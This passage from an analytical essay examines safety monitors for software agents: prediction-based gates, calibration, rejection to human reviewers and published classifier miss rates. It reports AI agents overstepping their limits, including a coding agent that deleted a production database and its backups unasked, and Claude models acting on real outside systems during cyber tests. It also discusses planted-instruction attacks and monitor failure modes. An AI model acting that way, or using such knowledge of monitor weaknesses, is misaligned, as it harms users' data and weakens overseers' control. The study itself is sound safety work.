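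ReGuard needs far more experience. Its driving version trained for 400,000 iterations and began by choosing 95% of its actions at random, which is acceptable only where failures do little harm. Pandya and colleagues name the lack of simulators with reliable safety outcomes as an open problem for many kinds of agent. A simulator is also a world model, and a monitor trained in it learns its errors. If every backup in the simulator restores correctly, ReGuard would learn that deleting a volume with a listed backup is safe, and more training in that simulator would not correct the mistake.

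## Language models that predict what a software agent's action will do

ProbGuard needed recorded failures, and ReGuard needed a simulator in which failures could occur. A large language model is trained on manuals, bug reports and forum posts that describe many failures, so engineers can ask it what a proposed action will do. This method works for almost any software, but it produces predictions as text, for which there is no standard way to set a safety margin.

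### From a screen to a risk score

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own observations. An agent is setting up a Python project whose instructions don't mention a virtual environment (a separate copy of Python for one project), so it may change the version of Python that the whole system uses. The project then runs, but the package manager and other critical services depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A monitor that judges only the current screen would probably allow the command as a routine upgrade.

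SafePred gives a language model a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, a list of safety policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan. The model then predicts the action's immediate and delayed consequences. For the Python command, it would predict that the new version installs and the project starts to work, but that the package manager later breaks and is hard to restore. SafePred does not predict the steps in between, because errors accumulate along a chain of predictions.

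The model then lists the policies these consequences would violate, and the action gets a risk score. If the score is above 0.7, the action does not run, and the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, such as creating a virtual environment. The agent then revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

The threshold makes no allowance for a wrong prediction. The score reflects how serious the predicted violations are, and SafePred has no estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. In the four cases that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, every blocked action scored 0.8 and every corrected one scored 0.0. If most scores cluster like this, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 would change very little. If the language model's prediction misses the fact that the package manager needs the old Python, the command scores 0.0 and passes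 at any threshold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SafePred depends on accurate and calibrated predictions, and leave adaptive thresholds to future work.

### Results on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from WASP, where an attacker has planted instructions in the pages the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model, Qwen3-Max, made the predictions. They compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a monitor that checks actions against policies without predicting the future.

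| | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Monitors do not usually raise task completion. One likely reason SafePred did is that it also works as a second planner. One of its policies requires every action to advance the user's task, so it blocks pointless repetition and suggests a better action. When a small model with eight billion parameters made the predictions, completion on OS-Harm was 23%, about the same as with no monitor.

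SafePred is mainly meant to prevent delayed harm, but the evidence that it does so is thin. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk. The agent followed the policies in 41 of them without a monitor and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 with just a safety reminder in the prompt, but then completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35%, which seems to be the figure for all 100 tasks repeated by mistake. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a monitor. Nearly all of the improvement in compliance came from tasks with immediate risks, where it rose from 46 to 55 of 56 tasks on OS-Harm and from 46 to 82 of 84 on WASP.

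SafePred did much worse when the developers of a rival system tested it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DreamGuard* that it flagged between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs on four other benchmarks. In a live test with 100 tasks, SafePred raised the share of dangerous tasks in which the agent stayed safe from 19% to 42%, but lowered completion of harmless tasks from 94% to 67%. Rivals have little reason to tune a competitor's system, which may explain some of the poor results. But in their own tests, Chen and colleagues had given SafePred policies taken from the papers that introduced each benchmark, and a company deploying an agent would not have such a list of dangers in advance.

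### Other uses of a prediction

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate phones. It first screens the user's request. Before each tap, it describes in words the screen it expects next and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task. SeerGuard produces no score, so it has no threshold to which a margin could be added.

On 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks, the published scores imply that SeerGuard cut one agent's completion rate on high-risk tasks from 43% to 13%. Refusals of low-risk tasks rose from 0% to 17%. Yu and colleagues also tested the model's predictions with yes-or-no questions about what the next screen would show. The model answered 76% correctly, compared with 83% for people and about 50% for guessing. SeerGuard's safe or unsafe label does not indicate whether the prediction behind it was wrong.

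*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) runs on the server that supplies an agent with tools. It predicts the state that the agent's current action will lead to and, before the agent chooses its next action, removes any tools that could cause irreversible harm in that state. For example, it might remove the tool for switching off the firewall from an agent with administrator access, which might then open a single port instead. As a backup, SafeMCP blocks the current action if the predicted state is itself unsafe.

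This avoids many refusals, because the agent never proposes the dangerous action. As with the safe sets used for robots, a state from which failure is unavoidable counts as unsafe in SafeMCP. In theory, SafeMCP permits only actions with zero probability of reaching an unsafe state. In practice, both the list of tools and the backup rely on the same model's predictions, with no margin for error, so one wrong prediction can make both fail.

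*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short forecast of how the run will continue, then read the forecast and give a verdict. Training rewards each forecast separately for resembling what happened and for leading to a correct verdict. Rewarding resemblance alone raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 7.2% to 14.5%, averaged over three benchmarks.

Xiong and colleagues also replaced the forecast with a summary of what actually happened next, which no real monitor could have. Attacks then succeeded 5.2% of the time, so even a correct forecast removed only about a quarter of the remaining failures. A margin for forecast error could hardly have removed more. The verdict is again only a label, with no estimate of uncertainty.

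DreamGuard is the only one of the five systems that sets its thresholds from data. A small network keeps a running summary of the agent's steps and predicts the next latent state in about 25 milliseconds. It uses this to compute one score for immediate danger and a combined score that also counts danger building up over several steps. A high score for immediate danger blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold.

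Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs, using the highest score in each run. Like UNISafe's disagreement threshold, these limit false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, engineers would have to calibrate on dangerous runs, as Mootz and colleagues did for the ball in the maze.

The limit on false alarms also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. On the benchmark that supplied those runs, DreamGuard raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs and missed 3.7% of unsafe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe runs and missed 23% to 26% of unsafe ones.

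### Advice and veto

Most of the results above compare whole systems, so they can't show whether the predictions were right or whether they caused the differences in results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four language models with three levels of involvement for the predictions. At the first level, the agent received no predictions. At the second, it could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. At the third, a gate checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision, as SafePred does. Normally the same language model served as agent and predictor.

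One set of tasks, HarnessAudit, consists of office workflows such as filing a compliance report. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls when the agent uses tools, data or channels without permission. Its completion score gives partial credit.

| Agent's model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
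| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate raised safety by 3 to 10 points for all four agents, but it also clearly reduced how much work two of them completed. Advice made two agents safer and two less safe.

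The gate helped only one of the four agents on the other set, IS-Bench, which consists of simulated household tasks. The share of tasks completed with every safety check passed rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini and fell by 0.6 to 7 percentage points for the other three agents.

Some of these differences are probably noise, and Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's share of safe completions was 27.5% without access to predictions and 22.0% with it. The model never asked for advice in these tasks, so the content of the predictions cannot explain the gap. In the office tasks, three separate baselines for Qwen scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4, so its gain of 8.3 points from the gate looks real. With predictions from two other companies' models, the gains were only 2.7 and 3.7 points.

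The gate also made the models process 6.3 times as much text per task in the office workflows and about 3.2 times as much in the household tasks, because each revision needs a new prediction and the models reread the history each time.

Advice had little effect partly because agents requested it in only 25% to 47% of office tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also reports that agents seldom requested simulations, and that they often overrode them with their own overconfident reasoning.

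Agents can also treat a favorable forecast as permission. In one office task, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a prediction before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violations and returned a risk of 0.0. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. In all three of Qwen's comparisons, safety was 3.4 to 5.9 points lower with advice than without it, and false reassurance of this kind could be one cause.

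A gate can make the same mistake. In a household task, an agent was to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt and suggested switching the strip off, which the simulator did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output stated that the strip was still live but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The agent poured, and the safety check failed. A lower threshold would have stopped this action but would not have helped with the report that scored 0.0.

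### Accuracy and recall

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately, using seven prediction models on recorded runs. Each model received the start of a run and a proposed action, then predicted whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The furthest action tested was the sixth in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most actions are harmless. Suppose 5 actions in 100 are risky and a predictor flags only one of them, with no false alarms. Its accuracy is 96%, but its recall, the share of risky actions that it catches, is 20%. A predictor that never flags anything would be 95% accurate. Recall is the better measure for a monitor because one minus recall is the miss rate. Zhao and colleagues found fairly high accuracy alongside low recall.

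Yu and colleagues report a similar case in their tests of SeerGuard. They compared their base model with a version that other researchers had trained further to predict phone screens. The further-trained version was slightly more accurate on the next screen (71%, against 70% for the base model) but caught fewer of the unsafe runs (51%, against 64%). Also training on examples of risk brought the share caught to 79%, with false alarms on about 40% of safe runs.

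Recall also tends to fall as models predict further ahead. Zhao and colleagues plot recall but don't tabulate it, and they describe pronounced drops after the first action for several models, even where accuracy held steady. Some of the curves for household tasks recovered at later steps. In the office tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's recall was lower at every later step than at the first, whether it had the full policies or only rules extracted from other examples. At the sixth step, with the full policies, predicting the intermediate events one by one gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging directly. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept its recall comparatively stable when it judged directly.

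This test is harder than a monitor's job. To judge the fourth action from now, a predictor must guess both what the agent will choose to do and what will result. It must also name the exact step. If it predicts a violation at the fifth action and the violation comes at the fourth, the test counts one miss and one false alarm, although the warning would still be useful from a monitor.

### Replacing the prediction

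Zhao and colleagues then kept the gate and changed what it received. Some versions replaced the explanation with unrelated text or filler, or deleted it. One switched each prediction between risky and safe. In the last version, software ran the proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the current state, and reported the actual result.

For Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks, the main results were:

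| What the gate and the agent received | Safety | Completion | Safety if the agent skipped tasks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 | – |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| Unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 | 96.2 |
| True outcomes from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

The last column is a rough calculation that does not come from the study, and the next part explains it.

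Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when the predictions are corrupted, so the gains need not come from using the content of valid predictions. The test with unrelated text supports this only for the explanation, because the gate still received the predictor's original verdict, risky or not. The gate could still block the actions that the predictor considered risky, but the agent no longer learned why. The result suggests that, for Qwen, the safety gains came from the verdict, and the explanation helped the agent find another way to finish the task.

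The models also differed. Unrelated text raised safety and lowered completion for GLM, as it did for Qwen, but for Gemini it lowered both.

Only the reversed version changed the verdict. Most actions in an office task are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of them and the agent gets almost nothing done. With the gate reversed, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

### Interruption or foresight

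An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so any monitor that interrupts often enough will improve this safety score. The last column of the table estimates how much of each gain could come from inaction alone. The estimate assumes that the agent skips randomly chosen tasks until its completion score falls to the observed level, and that each skipped task scores 100 for safety and 0 for completion.

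With normal predictions, skipping tasks would raise Qwen's safety by only 0.3 points, and the actual gain was 8.3. The same calculation gives 67.9 for GLM and 73.9 for GPT-5.6-Terra, where the gate achieved 74.5 and 78.3. Lost work therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. With reversed predictions, Qwen's safety was 6 points lower than skipping tasks at random would have made it, and GLM's was 4 points lower. That is what one would expect if the predictor's verdicts contained real information and the reversed gate was letting the risky actions through. (Gemini, which did almost nothing, doesn't fit this pattern.)

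Still, a gate can select the right actions without predicting their effects. Many violations in the office tasks are visible in the action itself, such as opening a record that the agent's role does not cover, so a monitor that only compared each action with the policies might catch just as many. Making the agent reconsider could also help, whatever reason it is given. To separate these effects, Zhao and colleagues would have needed to test a gate with the same model and policies but no prediction, and another that blocked actions at random equally often. They tested neither, so their results cannot establish how much prediction contributes.

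On Xiong and colleagues' three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 43% of the time with no monitor, 15% with a monitor trained without forecasts, and 7% with the full system. The monitor without forecasts therefore achieved about four fifths of the full system's reduction in successful attacks. Forecasts helped most on computer tasks whose risks lie in the plan, where they cut the attack success rate from 21% to 7.5%. SafePred's labeling test also suggests that much of a monitor's performance does not depend on forecasts. SafePred correctly labeled recorded web actions as safe or unsafe 90.6% of the time, compared with about 89.5% for two monitors that make no predictions.

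I think these results provide a clearer case for checking each action against a policy before it is taken than for forecasting its effects. Forecasting is probably worthwhile only where harm is delayed, and the benchmarks contain few such cases.

### Running the action on a copy

A sandbox replaces the prediction of the next step with an observation, so the model mismatch for that step should be close to zero. With true outcomes instead of predictions, safety scores fell slightly for Qwen, from 85.1 to 84.7, and for GLM, from 74.5 to 73.8. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion score also rose slightly. Wrong predictions were therefore probably not the main problem for Qwen and GLM, and a margin for errors in predicting the next step would have had little to correct in those two models.

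Violations remained because the sandbox tested one action at a time, using only the available safety checks. An action can pass these checks and still make a later violation possible. For example, an agent might copy a confidential file to a folder that it later shares. The checks can also miss rules that the benchmark enforces.

A sandbox could work very well for the Python command. Software would change the Python version on a copy of the machine and then run the package manager, which would fail within seconds. Someone has to think of running the package manager, though, because the installation itself would succeed. A copy also can't show effects outside the machine, such as how a customer reacts to an email or whether a bank reverses a payment. For the agent that wants to delete a storage volume, a copy of the server would show which files disappear, but it would not reveal that the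 backup is missing unless the test included restoring it.

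## Sending uncertain cases to a human

Some effects can't be tested on a copy or predicted reliably. When a monitor can't determine whether an action is harmful, it can pass the action to a person instead of judging it. Engineers call this rejection. How much this helps depends on whether the monitor rejects the right cases and on what the person does with them.

### The cheapest of three options

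The standard rule for rejection, which Chow published in 1970, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that a harmful action costs 10,000 if the monitor allows it, a harmless action costs 10 if the monitor blocks it, and a review costs 5. If the probability of harm is *p* and the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- allow: 10,000*p*
- block: 10(1 − *p*)
- ask: 5

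Allowing has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.05%, and blocking does when *p* is above 50%. Between those limits, the monitor should ask a human reviewer. Without a reviewer, the monitor would switch from allowing to blocking at about 0.1%.

The monitor needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a limit, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. For example, it blocks an action whether the probability is 60% or 95%. This makes the rule easier to use because, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), exact probabilities are impossible to know in practice.

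Suppose the monitor's estimates may be up to ten times too low. An estimate of 0.03% could then mean a true risk of 0.3%, at which asking a human is cheaper than allowing the action. To be sure that the true risk is below 0.05%, the monitor may allow only actions it estimates at below 0.005%. The upper limit stays at 50%, because a higher true risk would only strengthen the case for blocking. The margin for model error therefore widens the range of estimates that the monitor sends to a human. This costs money when the original estimate was right. For example, at a true risk of 0.01%, the monitor spends 5 on a review to avoid an expected loss of 1.

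### A robot that asks which bowl

KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, was an early use of rejection with language models, though the models it ran on are now outdated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. Conformal calibration on 400 scenarios with known answers sets a minimum score. If only one option reaches the minimum, the robot carries it out. If several do, the robot asks the person to choose. For tasks with several steps, calibration uses whole sequences and scores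 each by its least certain correct step, so the guarantee covers the entire task.

They tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly hidden preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

| | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
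| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, never asking | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but it asked for help in most trials. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their probabilities reached a set total, had to ask even more often to achieve the same share of correct plans. It asked in every sorting trial and in 81% of the kitchen trials. A worse model leads to more reviews, but the guarantee still holds. With GPT-3.5, which favored the last two answer letters whatever they stood for, KnowNo still met the kitchen target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

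The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the text given to the model describes every relevant object. It is also an average over all trials, including those in which the robot asked for help. In the kitchen trials, the robot acted alone 33% of the time, and the guarantee allowed it to fail in 15% of all trials. If all of these failures happened when the robot acted alone, it would be wrong in almost half the cases where it seemed sure.

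*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) measured this gap for decision systems built on two language models, in nine environments that differed from the training conditions. Using conformal sets with a 10% target, the systems built on one model answered 54% of cases and got 24.5% of those wrong, while those built on the other answered 74% and got 12.1% wrong. Using rules designed to limit errors among answered cases, the systems answered between 33% and 60% of cases with an average error between 5% and 6.4%, but still exceeded the limit in three to six of 27 tests.

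### Phones and tool calls

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate phones. A trained model scores the risk of each tap, and the phone carries out the tap only if the score is no higher than a threshold set by conformal calibration. A second model evaluates each rejected tap and has the agent reconsider, stop or ask the user, so only some rejections reach a person.

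The user sets a budget for harm. Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula divides by all proposed actions, including the rejected ones, so if the phone carries out half of them, up to 2% of those carried out may be harmful. If fewer than 1% of the proposed actions are harmful to begin with, the monitor can meet the budget by allowing everything. At the costs in the example above, a 1% rate of harm costs an average of 100 per action, twenty times as much as a review.

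On 150 high-risk tasks, CORA had a higher harm rate than the same kind of agent without a guard (4.4% against 3.6%), but it handled more tasks correctly (80% against 44%). Its rate of needless interventions was 19% on these tasks and 0.42% on 150 benign ones. On another benchmark, CORA detected 76% of unsafe cases with a false-alarm rate of 54%, so the 0.42% rate may not hold elsewhere.

Averages can also hide failures in the most dangerous part of an action. A payment has an amount, a message and a recipient, and an attacker cares mostly about the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that fields like the recipient made up about 12% of all fields in its tests. If every violation falls in those fields, a 1% budget across all fields allows violations in about 8% of them. In one test with a 10% budget, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the monitor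 had let through every attacked recipient field. The maze filter that missed a rare kind of hazard had the same weakness.

Their remedy sets a separate threshold for each kind of field and either sends doubtful values to a person or reverts them to what the user specified. This kept recipient violations at or below 0.3% with a 1% budget, but only 9% to 15% of useful work got through. It also needs calibration examples of each kind of field. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, which is too few to support a limit below 1/23, or about 4%.

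### Whether a monitor knows when it is wrong

Chow's rule works only if the monitor's probabilities roughly match real frequencies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests this for nine guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. It groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. The smallest average gap for any model was 14.4 percentage points on users' requests and 11.4 on chatbots' responses. Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On requests that attackers had disguised, one model still classified well, but its gap was 34.9 points.

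These models are two years old and judged text instead of actions. Newer results for agents are similar, though most concern agents that assess their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated a 77% chance that it had succeeded, when the actual rate was 22%. Telling the model to search for bugs in its work tended to give the best calibration, but some overconfidence remained. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, improved calibration by training a simple model on signals from the agent's whole run.

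Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but helped separate likely successes from likely failures. A good ranking is enough for conformal calibration, which finds the threshold from labeled cases. A monitor can be well calibrated without ranking actions usefully. If 1% of actions are harmful, a monitor that gives every action a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are harmful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also describes this limit.

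The quality of the ranking varies a lot. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) had three small language models judge agents' actions and measured how often each ranked a violation above a compliant action. Two did so about 80% of the time on one benchmark. The third did so between 50% (chance) and 65% of the time, depending on the prompt.

A limit as low as 0.05% is hard to check for any monitor. By the rule of three, establishing at 95% confidence that the true harm rate is below this limit takes about 6,000 allowed actions without any harm. The result may no longer hold if the agent changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads and can't in general be carried over to another agent.

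### Doubt that observation can remove

Some uncertainty exists only because nobody has checked the relevant facts. For example, the command "make clean" usually deletes files that can be regenerated, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, which may be a build folder or the source code. Neither a monitor that reads only the command nor a person who sees only the command in an approval prompt can tell which it will delete.

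*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a monitor that runs each command in a sandbox with the network switched off. Caper condenses the recorded effects into a report of a few kilobytes, which a language model compares with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks with harmful behavior hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless tasks. Giving the model predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms. Giving it observed effects reduced both, which no choice of threshold could have done.

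Suppose the monitor estimates a 1% chance that the storage volume's backup is missing. By Chow's rule, it should ask a person, which carries a loss of 5. If a test restore carries a loss of 1 and would settle the question, the monitor should run it first. A person is the better source when the monitor is unsure what the user wants, as with the two bowls.

Confident errors are different because nothing prompts the monitor to check the facts or ask a person. Suppose the backup log wrongly lists a complete backup and the monitor puts the risk of deletion at 0.001%. Even after multiplying that estimate by ten, it allows the deletion, and no person sees the case. Several models can make the same mistake, as the ensembles behind the robot filters did. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined, where the classifier misjudged the user's consent, were also confident errors.

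Checks that don't depend on the model's confidence can catch some of these errors. Caper, for example, runs every command. A company could also require a review for every irreversible deletion, in line with Partnership on AI's advice to base controls on stakes and reversibility. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing a random sample, but such audits are slow to find rare errors. If 1 in 200 allowed actions is harmful, someone auditing 20 a day would need about a month to have a 95% chance of finding one. With 1,920 allowed actions a day, nearly 300 harmful ones would have gone through by then.

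### Error rates from two laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results for the classifiers that approve their coding agents' actions:

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic: synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI: synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |

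The rows don't show which classifier is better, because the companies used different cases. Anthropic's 17% is the only figure from real behavior, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the OpenAI figures in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* and note that OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous cases for a test. Their planted-instruction figure covers three types of attack. The share of misses rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers consider many of these too minor to block.

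Both systems rarely involve the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The classifier approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and only three reached the user. Anthropic's classifier likewise returns its reason for a denial to the agent, and the software involves the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

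Chow's rule supports this design. If the agent can usually find another way, the loss from a block may be 4 instead of 10. That is less than the loss from a review, so asking a human never gives the lowest loss.

### Eighty reviews a day

If a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and the monitor sends 4% of them to a human, that person has 80 cases to review. At three minutes each, that takes four hours. If a wider uncertainty band doubled the share to 8%, the reviews would take eight hours, a full working day.

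The calculation so far assumed a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer recognizes only a share *r* of harmful actions and approves everything else, asking costs 5 + 10,000*p*(1 − *r*), and the limits change:

| Harmful actions the reviewer catches | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.051% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 0.056% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 0.071% | 0.17% |
| 50% or fewer | 0.1% | 0.1% |

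In the last row there is no band, so the monitor should never send a case to a human. Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the planted commands, were far below that point. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so their second check would have added very little. A specialist reviewing a few serious cases might do much better.

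A high approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve without thinking. But if two of 80 cases are harmful, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97.5% of the cases. The planted commands and the fall in the testers' catch rate over a session are better evidence. Users do object when asked a broader question, and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

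Widening the band of cases sent to a human can let more harm through, because reviewers pay less attention to each case as volume grows. Suppose the 80 riskiest cases each day contain four harmful actions and the next 80 contain one. A reviewer who sees only the first 80 and catches 90% of the harmful actions stops 3.6 a day on average. If reviewing all 160 cuts the catch rate to 60%, the reviewer stops only three.

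People also avoid the questions, as F-16 pilots did when they switched off their warning systems. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

### When waiting does harm

Chow's rule assigns every review the same penalty, but a review does more harm when the action can't wait. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an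 answer that they added to the congestion.

A queue like this grows quickly. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 20 arrive, 300 are waiting after half an hour, and the newest will wait another 30 minutes. Staffing based on an average day fails because one event makes many cars uncertain at once. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered could also matter.

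Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo paused its service and later began sending its cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This information, which the cars had lacked, reduces the number of questions they send to humans.

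In the worked example, asking a human stops being worthwhile once delay raises the loss from a review to about 10, because blocking the action then causes no greater loss. But a car that stops in an intersection to wait for an answer has already blocked the action, and the stop itself causes the harm. Such a system needs a fallback that stays safe for as long as the answer takes, such as pulling over before it asks. An agent asking to delete a storage volume can usually leave it alone until someone replies, unless the disk will fill up first and halt the services that write to it.

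## Which parts of a control margin carry over to software agents

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because they were on the same volume.

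PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the data.

### Could a monitor have made the same mistake?

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of an earlier action is weak evidence of what caused that action, but the deletion would have been harmless only if that guess had been right.

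Neither company reports testing a monitor on this case, so we can only infer what one would have done. A monitor that read only the command would have seen a volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits that doesn't name an environment. A monitor that also read the agent's messages might have accepted the guess as fact.

The monitor could also have been wrong about whether the deletion was reversible. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface (API), which the agent used, erased them immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the same call eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window in the volumes documentation applied only to the dashboard. But according to the API documentation, deletion was permanent, so the monitor's prediction would have depended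 on which page it had read.

A probability margin would have stopped the deletion only if the monitor had enough doubt. If it required 99% confidence that the volume belonged to staging and was 99.5% sure, it would have approved. A 48-hour delay would have worked better, because Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. A rule against deletions that the user hasn't requested would also have stopped the agent, without requiring any prediction about the volume.

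### A false premise that lasted for hours

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first disclosure, stated that the models believed the systems they found were part of a simulation.

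In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs. The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

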